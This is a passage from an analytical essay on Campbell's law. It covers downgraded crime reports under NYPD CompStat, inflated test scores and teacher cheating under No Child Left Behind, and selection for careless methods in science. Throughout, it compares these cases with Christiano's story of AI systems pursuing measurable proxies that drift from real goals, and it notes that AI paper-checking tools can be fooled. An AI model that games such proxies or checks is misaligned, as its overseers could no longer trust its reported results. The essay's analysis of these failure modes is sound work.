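| Knew of reports changed to make the figures look better | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crimes | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report crime accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

Eterno and colleagues conclude that CompStat began well and later went bad. Reported crime had fallen more than 60 percent by 2001, and they suggest that commanders who could no longer produce real declines of that size began faking them. This is plausible, and the pressure scores fit it. The first row of the table is weaker support than it looks, because the three groups were answering about different lengths of time. People who had retired before 1994 were asked to consider their whole careers, and everyone else only the years from 1994 onward. Someone who left in 1996 had two or three years of CompStat in which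 to see a doctored report, compared with about sixteen for someone who left in 2010. Some of the jump to 55.5 percent may just reflect the longer period. By the same reasoning, the trouble may have started earlier than the researchers think, since the middle group had seen slightly more manipulation in a few years than the oldest group had in entire careers.

The survey drew its sample from a database of retirees who had volunteered to help the department in emergencies, so it probably wasn't dominated by people hostile to the NYPD. Its larger limitation is that it counts officers who knew of manipulation, and that figure can't be converted into a number of crimes.

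### The tapes and the committee

Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, secretly recorded his superiors, and the *Village Voice* published the contents in 2010. On the tapes, supervisors at roll call tell officers not to take a robbery report from a victim who won't come back to the station house, which violated department procedures. According to HuffPost (2012), NYPD officials had Schoolcraft committed to a psychiatric hospital against his will after he presented his evidence. An internal investigation confirmed his allegations, but the department kept it secret until a reporter exposed it in 2012.

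The tapes also documented illegal quotas for tickets. Pedro Serrano, an officer in the Bronx, told Reply All about an overtime shift on which each officer had to write five. The officers in his van ticketed a man standing outside a shop and another sitting alone on a stoop, both for blocking pedestrian traffic. Edwin Raymond, who policed the subway, learned that the purpose of such stops was to find people wanted on warrants. He looked into the warrants and found that many existed only because someone had ignored an earlier quota ticket. One was for a 16-year-old girl who was sitting in a cell. The quotas were therefore creating many of the warrants that seemed to justify the stops. Christiano's imagined police coerce citizens to keep complaints down. New York's police had a different motive, but their quotas distorted police work as well as the statistics, as Campbell's law predicts.

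In January 2011 Raymond Kelly, then police commissioner, appointed three former federal prosecutors to a Crime Reporting Review Committee. They examined the department's internal audits from 2009 to 2011 but not the written complaints themselves. Their 2013 report called the audit program "robust", according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013), but also found that misclassification "may have an appreciable effect on certain reported crime rates" (quoted in Morganteen, 2013). Some precincts kept making "egregious" errors even though supervisors checked every report. The committee thought this could mean that the checks were not serious or, at worst, that the supervisors were complicit.

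### Records the police did not keep

None of this says whether crime really fell. Franklin Zimring, a criminologist, looked for records that the police had no hand in. In *The City that Became Safe* (Zimring, 2011), he compares police figures with three of them:

- The police reported an 82 percent fall in the homicide rate between 1990 and 2009. Health departments count deaths separately, and the two series moved together almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999.
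- The police reported a 94 percent fall in car theft. Insurance claims fell by just over 90 percent.
- The police reported an 84 percent fall in robbery. Killings during robberies, which are much harder to hide, fell by even more.

This is strong evidence that New York became far safer, but weaker evidence that the police figures were accurate by the end. The 94 percent fall in the police figures leaves 6 percent of the original thefts, while the insurers' 90 percent fall leaves 10 percent. If the insurers were right, the police were missing something like a third of the cars still being stolen in 2009, although changes in who bought insurance could also explain the gap. A long decline can be almost entirely real even if the latest figure, which commanders had to answer for, is badly wrong.

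The three checks also leave out felony assault and grand larceny, where officers have the most discretion. Eterno and colleagues cite hospital data showing that emergency room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline in assaults. Visits for gun assaults rose from 224 to 514. The figure of 224 seems implausibly low for a city with several hundred murders a year, so changes in hospital record-keeping may account for some of the increase. Still, the police figures for assault deserve less trust than those for murder.

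Zimring's comparison of New York with other large American cities suggests that downgrading did not produce the city's decline in crime. New York's advantage over the other cities was 21 to 32 percent of the 1990 level in robbery, burglary and car theft, but only 2 percent in larceny and 4 percent in assault. If downgrading had produced the decline, the advantage should have been largest in larceny and assault, which are the easiest to reclassify, unless the other cities were downgrading just as much.

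CompStat's share of the credit is less clear. About half of the decline in crime was part of a national drop, and New York also hired thousands of officers and concentrated them on high-crime streets. Zimring rates CompStat "probably effective" and says its specific effect can't be proven.

### Where the 80 and 40 percent come from

Clarke wrote that in one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent, while officers in interviews put the fall at about 40 percent. His only source was a podcast. The numbers match a statement that Eterno and Silverman (2012) released about their second survey. Eterno gave an interview for Reply All's *#128 The Crime Machine Part II* (2018), and the numbers probably reached Clarke that way.

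In the original, the 80 percent is the official decline in crime since 1990, over about two decades. Sixty percent of the retirees in the online survey doubted that figure. Most of the doubters thought crime had fallen by less, and their average guess was 42 percent. That average leaves out the retirees who trusted the official figure. Counting them at 80 percent would bring it to nearly 60 percent.

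The claim does not hold for crime in New York. Homicides and car thefts fell by twice as much as the doubters guessed, according to records that no police commander could edit. Their guess might be closer for larceny or assault, but nobody has shown that. Clarke also thought it plausible that pressure to meet the proxies left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat. Zimring's evidence suggests otherwise, though it doesn't settle the matter. Clarke's broader description, of a system that helped at first and later led officers to misreport crime and stop people unjustly, is much better supported.

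### Washington and Dallas

A similar dispute arose in Washington in the summer of 2025, when President Trump took control of the city's police for a month, citing crime that local officials said was already falling. The federal government accused the department of manipulating its figures, and the mayor asked the city's inspector general to investigate. Fields (2026), in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, reports that the inspector general examined data from 2015 through 2025 and found that the controls had broken down, but did not find fraud or intent. In 2013 the department had dissolved the independent unit that reviewed its crime reporting, and classification errors then went uncorrected. Removing independent review may be enough to make crime figures unreliable, even if nobody orders a cover-up.

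The Dallas city auditor is looking into whether the police have misreported violent crime, according to Focal News' *Dallas Launches Audit of Violent Crime Data After Auditor Flags Possible Misreporting* (2026). Police officials there say any errors are limited.

### The four questions in New York

The optimizers were precinct commanders and their staff, who knew what a robbery was. In the survey comments, retired officers described commanders who altered figures because they feared being humiliated at the meetings or losing their posts. The meetings also selected commanders by their figures. If those with rising figures lose their posts and those with falling figures win promotion, the department will fill with commanders who produce falling figures, whatever their intentions.

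New York mainly lost the reliability of some statistics and fair treatment for two groups: victims whose reports police did not take and people who got pointless tickets. The city still made progress on its goal of reducing crime, and the residents most at risk gained a great deal. Black and Hispanic men aged 15 to 44 were 13 percent of the population but accounted for about 65 percent of the reduction in homicides. Zimring notes that young men from the same groups also bore most of the aggressive policing. People could still tell that something was wrong, although an officer who tried to tell them ended up in a psychiatric ward.

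Records that people outside the police kept for their own reasons revealed the gap. Health officials count deaths and insurers count claims. Prosecutors were another check, raising 102 cases from misdemeanors to felonies in 2011, according to Communities United for Police Reform, a campaign group. These checks are patchy because a bicycle theft or a punch in the face leaves far fewer records than a killing.

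Errors in the crime figures were hard to correct because the commissioner controlled both the figures and access to the reports behind them, and the mayor who appointed him benefited from good news. When Mark Pomerantz, the head of a city anticorruption commission, asked to see crime reports, the police refused. Mayor Michael Bloomberg backed them, and Pomerantz resigned in 2005. Washington's inquiry began only after a rival government had a reason to dispute the numbers.

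Even so, the NYPD's control over its crime figures is limited. Vital City's *New York City's Crime Puzzle* puts index crime in 2025 at about 45 percent above its 2017 level, a rise that the department reported while still using CompStat. Murder, however, has fallen. Officer.com's *NYPD: Shootings, Murders Reach All-Time Lows* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the department announced the fewest murders for the first nine months of any year since CompStat began.

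## School test scores in the United States

Researchers can check a school's test scores by testing the pupils again, whereas Zimring had to find insurance claims and death records to check the New York police's crime figures. Researchers have done such retesting since about 1990, and the results are more mixed than critics of testing tend to suggest.

Testing was one of Campbell's own examples. Schools in Texarkana had hired contractors to teach struggling pupils and paid them according to gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the test. Campbell thought achievement tests were useful indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost their value and distorted teaching once the scores became the goal.

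### No Child Left Behind

American states attached consequences to tests well before the federal government did. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, count at least 29 states that had set up "minimum competency" tests by the end of the 1970s, typically as a condition of finishing high school. The pass marks were low, and pupils could retake the tests many times. In the 1990s several states began using tests to judge schools as well as pupils.

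Congress made this national policy with the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) describes the law's requirements for more than 90,000 public schools. Each state had to test pupils in reading and math every year from grade 3 to grade 8 and at least once in high school. The state defined a level called "proficient", and a school made "adequate yearly progress" if enough of its pupils reached it, both overall and within groups such as poor pupils and ethnic minorities. Every pupil was supposed to be proficient by the 2013–14 school year.

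Schools that took Title I money, the federal aid for schools with many poor pupils, faced increasingly severe penalties if they kept missing their targets. They had to let pupils move to other public schools, and later they could lose their staff or be completely restructured. Some states threatened all their low-scoring schools with such penalties, not just those that took Title I money.

The act also required states to identify "persistently dangerous" schools from reports of violence. Reported incidents then fell nearly to zero in hundreds of districts. Education Next attributes the drop to schools that stopped reporting incidents.

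### Giving the old test again

The first careful audit of test scores came a decade before the act. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third graders in a large, poor urban district that had switched from one commercial multiple-choice test, "Test C", to another, "Test B", after 1986. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools, four years after teachers had last had a reason to prepare pupils for it.

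Scores are in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is what a typical American pupil gets in the seventh month of third grade, so 0.1 is about a month of schooling.

| Math test | Score of the median school |
|---|---|
| Test C, 1986, last year of official use | 4.25 |
| Test B, 1987, first year of official use | 3.7 |
| Test B, 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C, 1990, given by the researchers | 3.83 |
| The same, scored against newer national norms | 3.7 |

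The official figures showed the district recovering from a bad year and doing better than ever, but its score on the old test had fallen by four months since 1986. The last row gives the fairest comparison with Test B because it uses norms from about the same time as Test B's. The score in that row matches the district's Test B score from the year when that test was unfamiliar. Two tests are never quite the same, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that little of the six-month rise between 1987 and 1990 came from better mathematical ability.

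To check whether pupils had simply not tried on a test that didn't count, Koretz and his co-authors gave about 135 pupils a different version of Test B a few weeks after the official one. Their scores were within a month of the official ones, which makes lack of effort an unlikely explanation, although practice could have made up for some of it. The result also suggests that teachers had taught the kinds of question used in Test B rather than drilling the exact questions. This seems to have helped pupils with any version of Test B, but much less with other tests.

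The evidence was weaker in reading. Scores on the old test had again fallen by about four months since 1986, but pupils who took both tests in 1990 did about equally well on each. In math, the typical pupil who took both was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a dissenting article, calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores "less than abundant". It lists this study first and points out that neither the district nor the tests are identified. This is a weakness, because outsiders cannot repeat the work. But districts would take part only if the researchers kept them anonymous, and one withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified anyway.

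Later comparisons used named states and a public test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). This federal test samples pupils across the country. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, the classroom teacher does not run the session, and no pupil or school gets a score, so the results have little effect on any teacher.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, used NAEP to check a celebrated rise in scores on the Texas state test. From 1994 to 1998, fourth graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between tests, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color, and most of that matched a national improvement. On the state test, minority pupils also appeared to be catching up with white pupils in reading,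 but NAEP scores did not confirm this.

Texas did much better in fourth-grade math, where its NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, much more than the nation's did. This improvement was real, though the state test exaggerated it too.

In Kentucky, fourth graders' reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state's gains were "bogus" and that parents care whether their children can read, not how they do on the state test. Kentucky's educators partly agreed with him. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which they credited their schools' initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge.

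### Teachers who changed the answers

The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who had gone beyond coaching, which is legal, and cheated, for example by filling in correct answers on their pupils' answer sheets. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt 2003) uses every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on the city's tests from 1993 to 2000.

Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating by teachers. The first was a sharp rise in a class's scores one year followed by little progress the next, because faked gains don't last. The second was an odd pattern in the answers, such as half of a weak class giving identical responses to a block of hard questions. Either sign can appear without cheating. In most classrooms the two were almost unrelated, but among the classrooms with the strangest answers, the share with a sharp rise followed by little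 progress was much higher. Jacob and Levitt attributed that excess to cheating and estimated it at 4 to 5 percent of classrooms a year.

This estimate is probably too low. When they doctored real answer sheets, changing six answers for half of a class, their method detected the cheating less than 60 percent of the time. It flagged a simulated good teacher with equally large gains only 2 percent of the time.

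To check suspicions of cheating, the Chicago schools retested more than 100 classrooms in 2002, a few weeks after the official test, under supervision that made cheating impossible. The table shows average gains in reading since the previous year. The citywide average gain on the official test was 14.3 points.

| Type of classroom | Gain on official test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
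| Ordinary gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Random selection (reading and math) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The second row is the saddest case: those teachers had produced about half of a normal year's progress, and cheating made them look average. The third row matters as much, because an official who distrusted every large gain would have accused the city's best teachers.

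Cheating also responded to incentives, as Campbell's law predicts. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils in certain grades who failed the tests. For a class well below average, each policy raised the chance of cheating on any one test by roughly half a percentage point, compared with an average of 1.1 percent. Cheating did not increase in classes well above average, which were at little risk from either policy. The increases occurred even though the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation in those years.

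### Pupils near the pass mark

Teachers who cheated did so most often for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, whose scores a few extra marks could raise above the norm.

Honest teachers had the same reason to concentrate on pupils just below the proficiency cutoff. Suppose one pupil is 5 points short of proficient and another is 40 short. The school's proficiency rate rises if the first gains 5 points, but not if the second gains 30 or if a pupil who was already proficient learns a great deal more. The English ambulance trusts had faced a similar threshold, but in schools it determined which children got attention.

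Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied this in Chicago after No Child Left Behind reached Illinois. According to Dee and Jacob's summary, pupils in the middle of the range, near the pass mark, improved, while those at the bottom did no better than before or did worse. A study in Washington state found that both the strongest and the weakest pupils did worse when their school was at risk of penalties. But a study of seven states found that the act generally raised scores on a low-stakes test, especially among weaker pupils. Schools evidently did not all ration their help in the same way. The position of the pass mark would have made a difference, because the higher it is, the less reason schools have to focus on the weakest pupils.

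### Paying for one task out of two

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why an incentive can do harm even when nobody cheats. Their "multitask" model, which they applied to teachers among other examples, describes a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for a measured task discourages work on the others, because the worker gives up pay by spending time on them.

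Suppose a teacher would willingly work 40 hours a week and lets the school decide how to divide them. Working any other total makes the teacher worse off by (total − 40)²/2. The school asks for 20 hours on skills that the test covers and 20 on everything else. Neither part is much use without the other, so suppose the value of the teaching is the product of the two numbers, which is 20 × 20 = 400.

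The school then offers a bonus of 5 for each hour on tested skills. Moving an hour from the rest to tested skills earns the teacher 5 and takes no extra effort, so the teacher moves every hour. A bonus of one cent would have the same effect. With the bonus of 5, the teacher also works longer, until the burden of another hour equals the 5 it pays. At a total of *T* hours that burden is *T* − 40, so the teacher stops at 45. All 45 hours go to tested skills and none to the rest, so the value is 45 × 0 = 0, even though time on tested skills has more than doubled.

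The assumption behind this disaster is that the two tasks are perfect substitutes to the teacher, who minds only the total. Real teachers may tire of drilling or like teaching the rest. To allow for that, let *x* and *y* be the hours above or below 20 on tested and untested work, and let the cost be

(*x*² + *y*² + 2*kxy*)/2.

This is the original cost when *k* = 1, and the two tasks don't compete when *k* = 0. As long as some untested work remains, the bonus leads the teacher to choose *x* = 5/(1 − *k*²) and *y* = −*kx*.

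| *k* | Hours on tested skills | Hours on the rest | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 444 |
| 0.8 | 33.9 | 8.9 | 301 |
| 1 | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, the same bonus does good when *k* is below about 0.68 and harm above it. Whether paying for test scores is a mistake therefore depends on how readily the measured work crowds out the rest. Nobody can tell that from the test scores, because they go up in every row.

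Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat salary can be the best contract for a job whose important parts are hard to measure. According to VoxEU, politicians were bringing objective measures into schools in the name of business practice in the same years that economists were working out why private firms rarely tie pay to such measures.

### Did children learn more?

The 2001 act applied everywhere at once, so there was no Scotland to compare with. Dee and Jacob got around this by noticing that some states had already been penalizing schools for poor scores in the 1990s. For those states the act changed little. For the others it was new. Dee and Jacob therefore took the NAEP scores of each group, worked out how far they had departed from their earlier trend after 2002, and subtracted one departure from the other:

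(new states − their earlier trend) − (old states − their earlier trend).

By 2007 the act had raised fourth graders' math scores by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the national range to about the 59th percentile. A well-known experiment with smaller classes in Tennessee had a similar effect. Both weak and strong fourth graders gained. In eighth grade the gains were smaller and went mainly to low achievers. Dee and Jacob found no consistent gain in fourth-grade reading.

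Other studies of NAEP scores had found no benefit, but most relied on national trends, which a recession or a new math curriculum could also have changed. One used a comparison like Dee and Jacob's, but its data ended in 2005 and it defined more narrowly which states had already been strict. The math result is probably right, and it is much better evidence than any rise in state scores because teachers had little reason to coach students for NAEP.

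NAEP math and reading scores cannot rule out the damage that the multitask model predicts, because they measure only the two subjects that the act rewarded. Critics accused schools of taking time for those subjects from history, art and music. A school that did so could have raised its pupils' scores on every math test while teaching them less of the other subjects. Manheim uses education as his example of a system whose goals, such as curious pupils and informed citizens, are long-term and partly in conflict, so no single measure fits them all.

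The improvement also didn't continue. Ravitch (2020), in *Daniel Koretz*, reproduced Koretz's conclusion that NAEP had shown no real progress in either subject for a decade, and for longer in reading.

### How the law loosened

A target of 100 percent proficiency was never realistic, and each year more schools came closer to missing it. The federal government relaxed the requirements in steps. From 2005 a pilot program let some states consider pupils' growth, and from 2011 the government granted states waivers from parts of the law. In 2015 Congress replaced the act with the Every Student Succeeds Act.

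The new law kept the annual tests in reading and math but dropped the national deadline and the fixed sequence of penalties. States now set their own goals, must include at least one other indicator of school quality in their ratings, and largely decide for themselves how to help the schools that do worst. *Establishing Achievable Goals* (Regenstein, Boer and Zavitkovsky, 2018) gives states advice on the new targets.

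Testing stopped when the pandemic closed schools in early 2020. It resumed under the same law, but Ho and Polikoff wrote in 2025 that states' policies differed even more than before. How much a bad score matters to a school therefore depends heavily on which state it is in. Ho and Polikoff see a pattern that goes back to the competency tests of the 1970s, in which politicians announce unrealistic goals and then allow more and more flexibility.

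### Comparing the schools with the proxy story

Most of what teachers and principals did to raise scores was not fraud. A teacher who spends March on practice questions is working hard at something the state has asked for. This is closer to the AI story than the case of the ambulance crews who rewrote their response times, because in Christiano's account the proxy can diverge from the goal without anyone intending to deceive. One difference from the AI story is that the teachers in Kentucky could say where their gains had come from.

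Pupils lost some teaching that the tests did not reward, and the weakest pupils in Chicago seem to have received less attention. Parents lost reliable information. A family whose child was in a classroom with cheating would have believed that the child was catching up when the child was falling behind. The family could have found out by listening to the child read, but the citizens in Christiano's story have no such safeguard.

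NAEP could reveal the inflation because it reports no results for individual schools. If the government published NAEP results school by school, principals would start preparing for it too. But without those results, NAEP can't show which schools have inflated their scores. *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal, 2013) makes a related point about state tests, which were designed to measure pupils but which officials then also used to judge teachers. Chicago's retests could identify individual classrooms, but only because the city agreed to them. The city later disciplined a number of teachers and principals.

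Congress could change the targets, and did so after almost 14 years. The audits don't seem to have been the main reason. The impossible deadline was a more pressing one, because nearly every school in the country stood to be labeled a failure. A state with equally inflated scores but an easier target would have had less reason to complain. In 2006, when NAEP scores were rising, the Department of Education cited them as proof that the law was working, although a report it had commissioned had warned that the law might not be the cause.

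## Publication counts in science

Academic science may have a proxy problem that can develop without anyone realizing it, whereas teachers who change pupils' answers and police officers who undervalue stolen goods to keep thefts out of the crime index know what they are doing. Universities want researchers who discover true things, but it can take decades to find out who they are, so hiring and grant committees often count papers. Evolutionary biologists who joined CNRS, the French national research agency, had published an average of 12.5 papers when hired in 2005 and 22 when hired in 2013.

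In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue that science could get worse even if no scientist cut corners on purpose, which is the usual worry. Labs differ in their methods, and some methods produce more papers. People from prolific labs get the jobs, and they train students to work as they do. Bad methods that produce more papers can therefore spread by selection, even among honest people. Honest people can produce false results. One team following the standard methods of its field found apparent neural responses to emotional stimuli in a dead salmon.

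### A model in which nobody cheats

Smaldino and McElreath checked their reasoning with a simulation of 100 labs. Each lab has a "power" *W*, the chance that it gets a positive result when its hypothesis is true. It also has a level of "effort" *e*, from 1 to 100, which is the care it takes to avoid a positive result when the hypothesis is false. Careful work is slow, so in each round a lab starts a study with probability

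1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*.

If the hypothesis is false, the lab gets a positive result anyway with probability

*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. One new hypothesis in ten is true.

These rules are enough to work out what a lab gains by being careless. With power at 0.8, a lab can expect the following over 1,000 rounds:

| Effort | Studies started | True findings published | False findings published | Share of papers that are false |
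|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 15 | 765 | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 88% |

The most careless lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the careful one. It also makes more true discoveries, because it tests more hypotheses, but readers can't tell which of its findings are true.

Selection happens at the end of each round, when the program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten more, and the one with the most credit for its publications founds a new lab, which inherits its methods, occasionally with a small random change. All the labs start with an effort of 75. Over a million rounds, average effort falls toward the minimum and false findings come to dominate the literature, although no lab changes its own methods.

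In another set of simulations, effort stayed fixed and statistical power could change. The labs evolved until they declared every hypothesis true. Smaldino and McElreath admit that no real field would tolerate this.

### Adding replication

The obvious remedy is replication, repeating a published study to see whether the result holds up, but in Smaldino and McElreath's model it only slowed the decline in effort. Effort still fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were replications, journals accepted every replication, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned.

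To see why, they compared careful and careless labs in a simpler version without evolution. With enough replication, careful labs did better on average, but the highest scores went to careless labs that were lucky and never got caught. In the full model, new labs descend mostly from the top scorers, so they inherit the carelessness.

One of the model's results about replication was wrong, though its main finding held up. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) report that Kohrt rebuilt the model from its written description, without help from the original pair, and got a different result for the runs in which labs could evolve how often they replicated. The original code had used the starting replication rate of 1 percent throughout instead of each lab's own rate. In the corrected version, replication climbs to nearly 100 percent of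 all studies and then falls. The extra replication doesn't help, because the labs produce careless replications, which are easy to publish.

### Has science actually got worse?

Smaldino and McElreath's evidence from real science concerns statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Small studies have low power. The two researchers collected 44 reviews of papers in the social and behavioral sciences between 1960 and 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so such a study would miss the effect about three times out of four. Power did not trend upward, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen had urged researchers to fix the problem in a much-cited 1962 paper.

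This is good evidence that advice alone doesn't work. It is weaker evidence for the model, because the model predicts that methods get worse and these figures are flat.

The model's pessimistic result also depends on its assumption that effort doesn't improve a lab's choice of hypotheses. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, instead assume that more effort helps a lab pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. In their simulations, effort could raise the share of true hypotheses from 1 percent to as much as 25 percent, and the labs then evolved toward careful work. When every lab got the better hypotheses regardless of effort, the labs evolved toward careless work, as in the original model. A careful lab that cuts its effort slightly picks worse hypotheses but still catches most of the false ones, so it publishes less. Cutting effort increases publications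 only for labs that already do little checking. A field can therefore settle into either careful or careless work, depending partly on where it starts.

The best test so far comes from psychology, where many well-known findings failed to replicate in the early 2010s. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025) examined the *p* values in 240,355 papers from 2004 to 2024. A *p* value is roughly the chance of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as a finding. Results that only just pass, between 0.01 and 0.05, replicate much less often, and their share fell in every branch of psychology. Bogdan's summary for the Association for Psychological Science, *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, adds that the median sample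 in social psychology grew from 80–100 people to about 250. The top journals used to publish weaker results than other journals and now publish stronger ones.

So the decline was not inevitable, at least in psychology. This is consistent with the model, which predicts decline only if nothing counteracts it, and in psychology a public embarrassment did. But career success still does not track stronger evidence. Researchers at the highest-ranked universities tend to publish the weakest *p* values, and Bogdan attributes about two-thirds of this to their preference for laborious and expensive topics. That is also a reason not to make *p* values the next target. Doing so would favor questionnaire studies of personality over experiments on memory, which get weaker *p* values, and nobody thinks psychologists should give up studying memory.

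A more direct test is whether prolific authors do less reliable work. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, used a machine learning model to estimate how likely each of 14,126 papers was to replicate. The estimates were slightly higher for authors who had published more, which would be a serious problem for Smaldino and McElreath's theory if the estimates were sound. But a published reply, *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (2023), found duplicate entries in the training data and showed that the estimates also tracked features such as writing style, which experienced authors may have mastered.

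### Do measurable goals win?

Ngo, who doubted that outside pressure would push institutions very far toward measurable goals, took Christiano to be relying on political and economic competition. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming competition would get any fiercer. Firms, governments and people pursue a mixture of goals, and those with easily measured ones succeed more, so they come to control a growing share of resources. This is close to what happens to the simulated labs. (The influence-seeking story also relies on selection, with training in place of hiring committees.)

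Ngo answered that this is true only of organizations whose success depends on people who watch a metric rather than on reality. A company that maximizes revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximizes *sustainable* revenue growth. He granted that an organization that depends on politicians could thrive on good figures if politicians looked at nothing else. But he thought politicians felt little pressure to care about figures, since they ignore most of what economists tell them about raising GDP.

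Christiano responded that making money, gaining users and surviving for a long time are also easily measured goals, and that firms benefit because their short-term figures lead to these. Nonprofits with a bottom-line metric also seemed to him better at achieving their aims, and he thought this was mainly because of internal coherence and stability.

The science case mostly supports Ngo. Selection works as Christiano described, but selection can reward false findings only because committees count papers without knowing which are true. By one estimate, researchers try to replicate less than 1 percent of psychological research, so false findings are seldom exposed.

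Still, occasional contact with reality, which is Ngo's condition, may not be enough when the rewards go to a few at the top. In the simulations with heavy replication, failed replications ruined many careless labs, but the ones lucky enough to survive still did best. The case provides little evidence about Christiano's last point, because labs have no equivalent of profit, and the winning labs are faster and less careful than the others but not more coherent.

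### Is "publish or perish" worth having?

Clarke contrasted academic publishing with CompStat. He thought the pressure to publish does some harm but is plausibly good on balance, since much important work still gets done and no clearly better system is available. He offered no measurements. Smaldino and McElreath agree that plenty of good science gets done, and they attribute this partly to hiring committees also considering the quality of the work and the esteem of colleagues.

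Their own model gives Clarke some unexpected support. In the table above, the most careless lab makes 60 percent more true discoveries than the careful one. If sorting true findings from false ones took no effort, science would be better off with careless labs. But someone has to go through 680 papers to find the 80 that are right, so the value of the system depends on how easily scientists can check one another's work.

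### Cheap papers and scarce reviewers

AI has made papers much easier to write, but journals have not found reviewers at the same pace. Gault (2026) reports for the news site 404 Media that submissions to arXiv, the largest server for papers not yet peer reviewed, doubled in two years and that its moderators were struggling to keep up. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, says that arXiv limited submissions to two a month in the autumn of 2026. That still allows 24 papers a year, more than those French biologists had published in total when they were hired in 2013. The editors of the education journal *Learning, Media and Technology* expected more than 2,000 submissions in 2026. Belshaw (2026), in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, complains that the editors' remedies target individual authors when the cause is the pressure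 to publish.

Some of the additional papers are surely good, since AI helps with research as well as with prose. The trouble is that reviewers have to find out which. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model what happens when they can't. Suppose an author has one unit of effort to divide between substance and appearance. Spending *e* on substance adds *e* − *e*²/2 to the paper's score, and spending the rest on appearance adds 2(1 − *e*), but only to the extent that reviewers don't check. If they check everything, the author does best by putting all the effort into substance. Now let submissions double while the capacity to check stays the same, so that reviewers can check only half. The expected score becomes

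*e* − *e*²/2 + ½ × 2(1 − *e*) = 1 − *e*²/2,

which is highest when *e* is zero. The author should put nothing into substance.

A conference might not notice the collapse of effort. If errors in unchecked judgments vary as much as true quality does, the paper's formula still gives a correlation of 0.89 between scores and quality. That formula treats every score as half-checked. If half the papers got a full check and the rest got none, the correlation would be 0.82. The total collapse of effort depends on the numbers used in this example, and the model has not been tested on real data, but it explains how a respected venue could be in trouble before its reputation suffers.

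AI reviewers could make this better or worse. You et al. argue that a system trained to imitate human reviews produces more scores without any more checking, and that developers should build tools that test the evidence, for example by comparing a paper's claims with its code. But checking tools can be gamed too. A 2024 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, showed that authors could get past an AI checklist assistant with made-up justifications. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes the same weakness in tools for vetting papers.

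### Selection instead of intent

Nobody in the simulation optimizes anything. In real science some of the gaming is deliberate, though probably not all of it. To show how easy gaming is, one group of researchers posted six fake papers that cited their own work, and their citation scores on Google Scholar jumped. But a scientist who learned a bad method from a respected teacher has nothing to feel guilty about, so an appeal to conscience, which might work on a police captain, would have no effect.

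Science loses reliable findings and the time people spend building on false ones. It may also lose some of its ability to notice the problem, and that possibility brings it closer to the AI proxy story than any of the earlier cases. Smaldino and McElreath note that psychologists' common misunderstandings of statistics nearly all make positive results more likely, while misunderstandings that would hurt a career are much less common. If selection has shaped what researchers believe about good method, the people best placed to object may see nothing wrong.

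Replication is the natural audit measure, but labs in the corrected simulation did replications carelessly because they earned credit for them. Real replication can also be slow. The coding error went uncorrected for more than six years, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught it.

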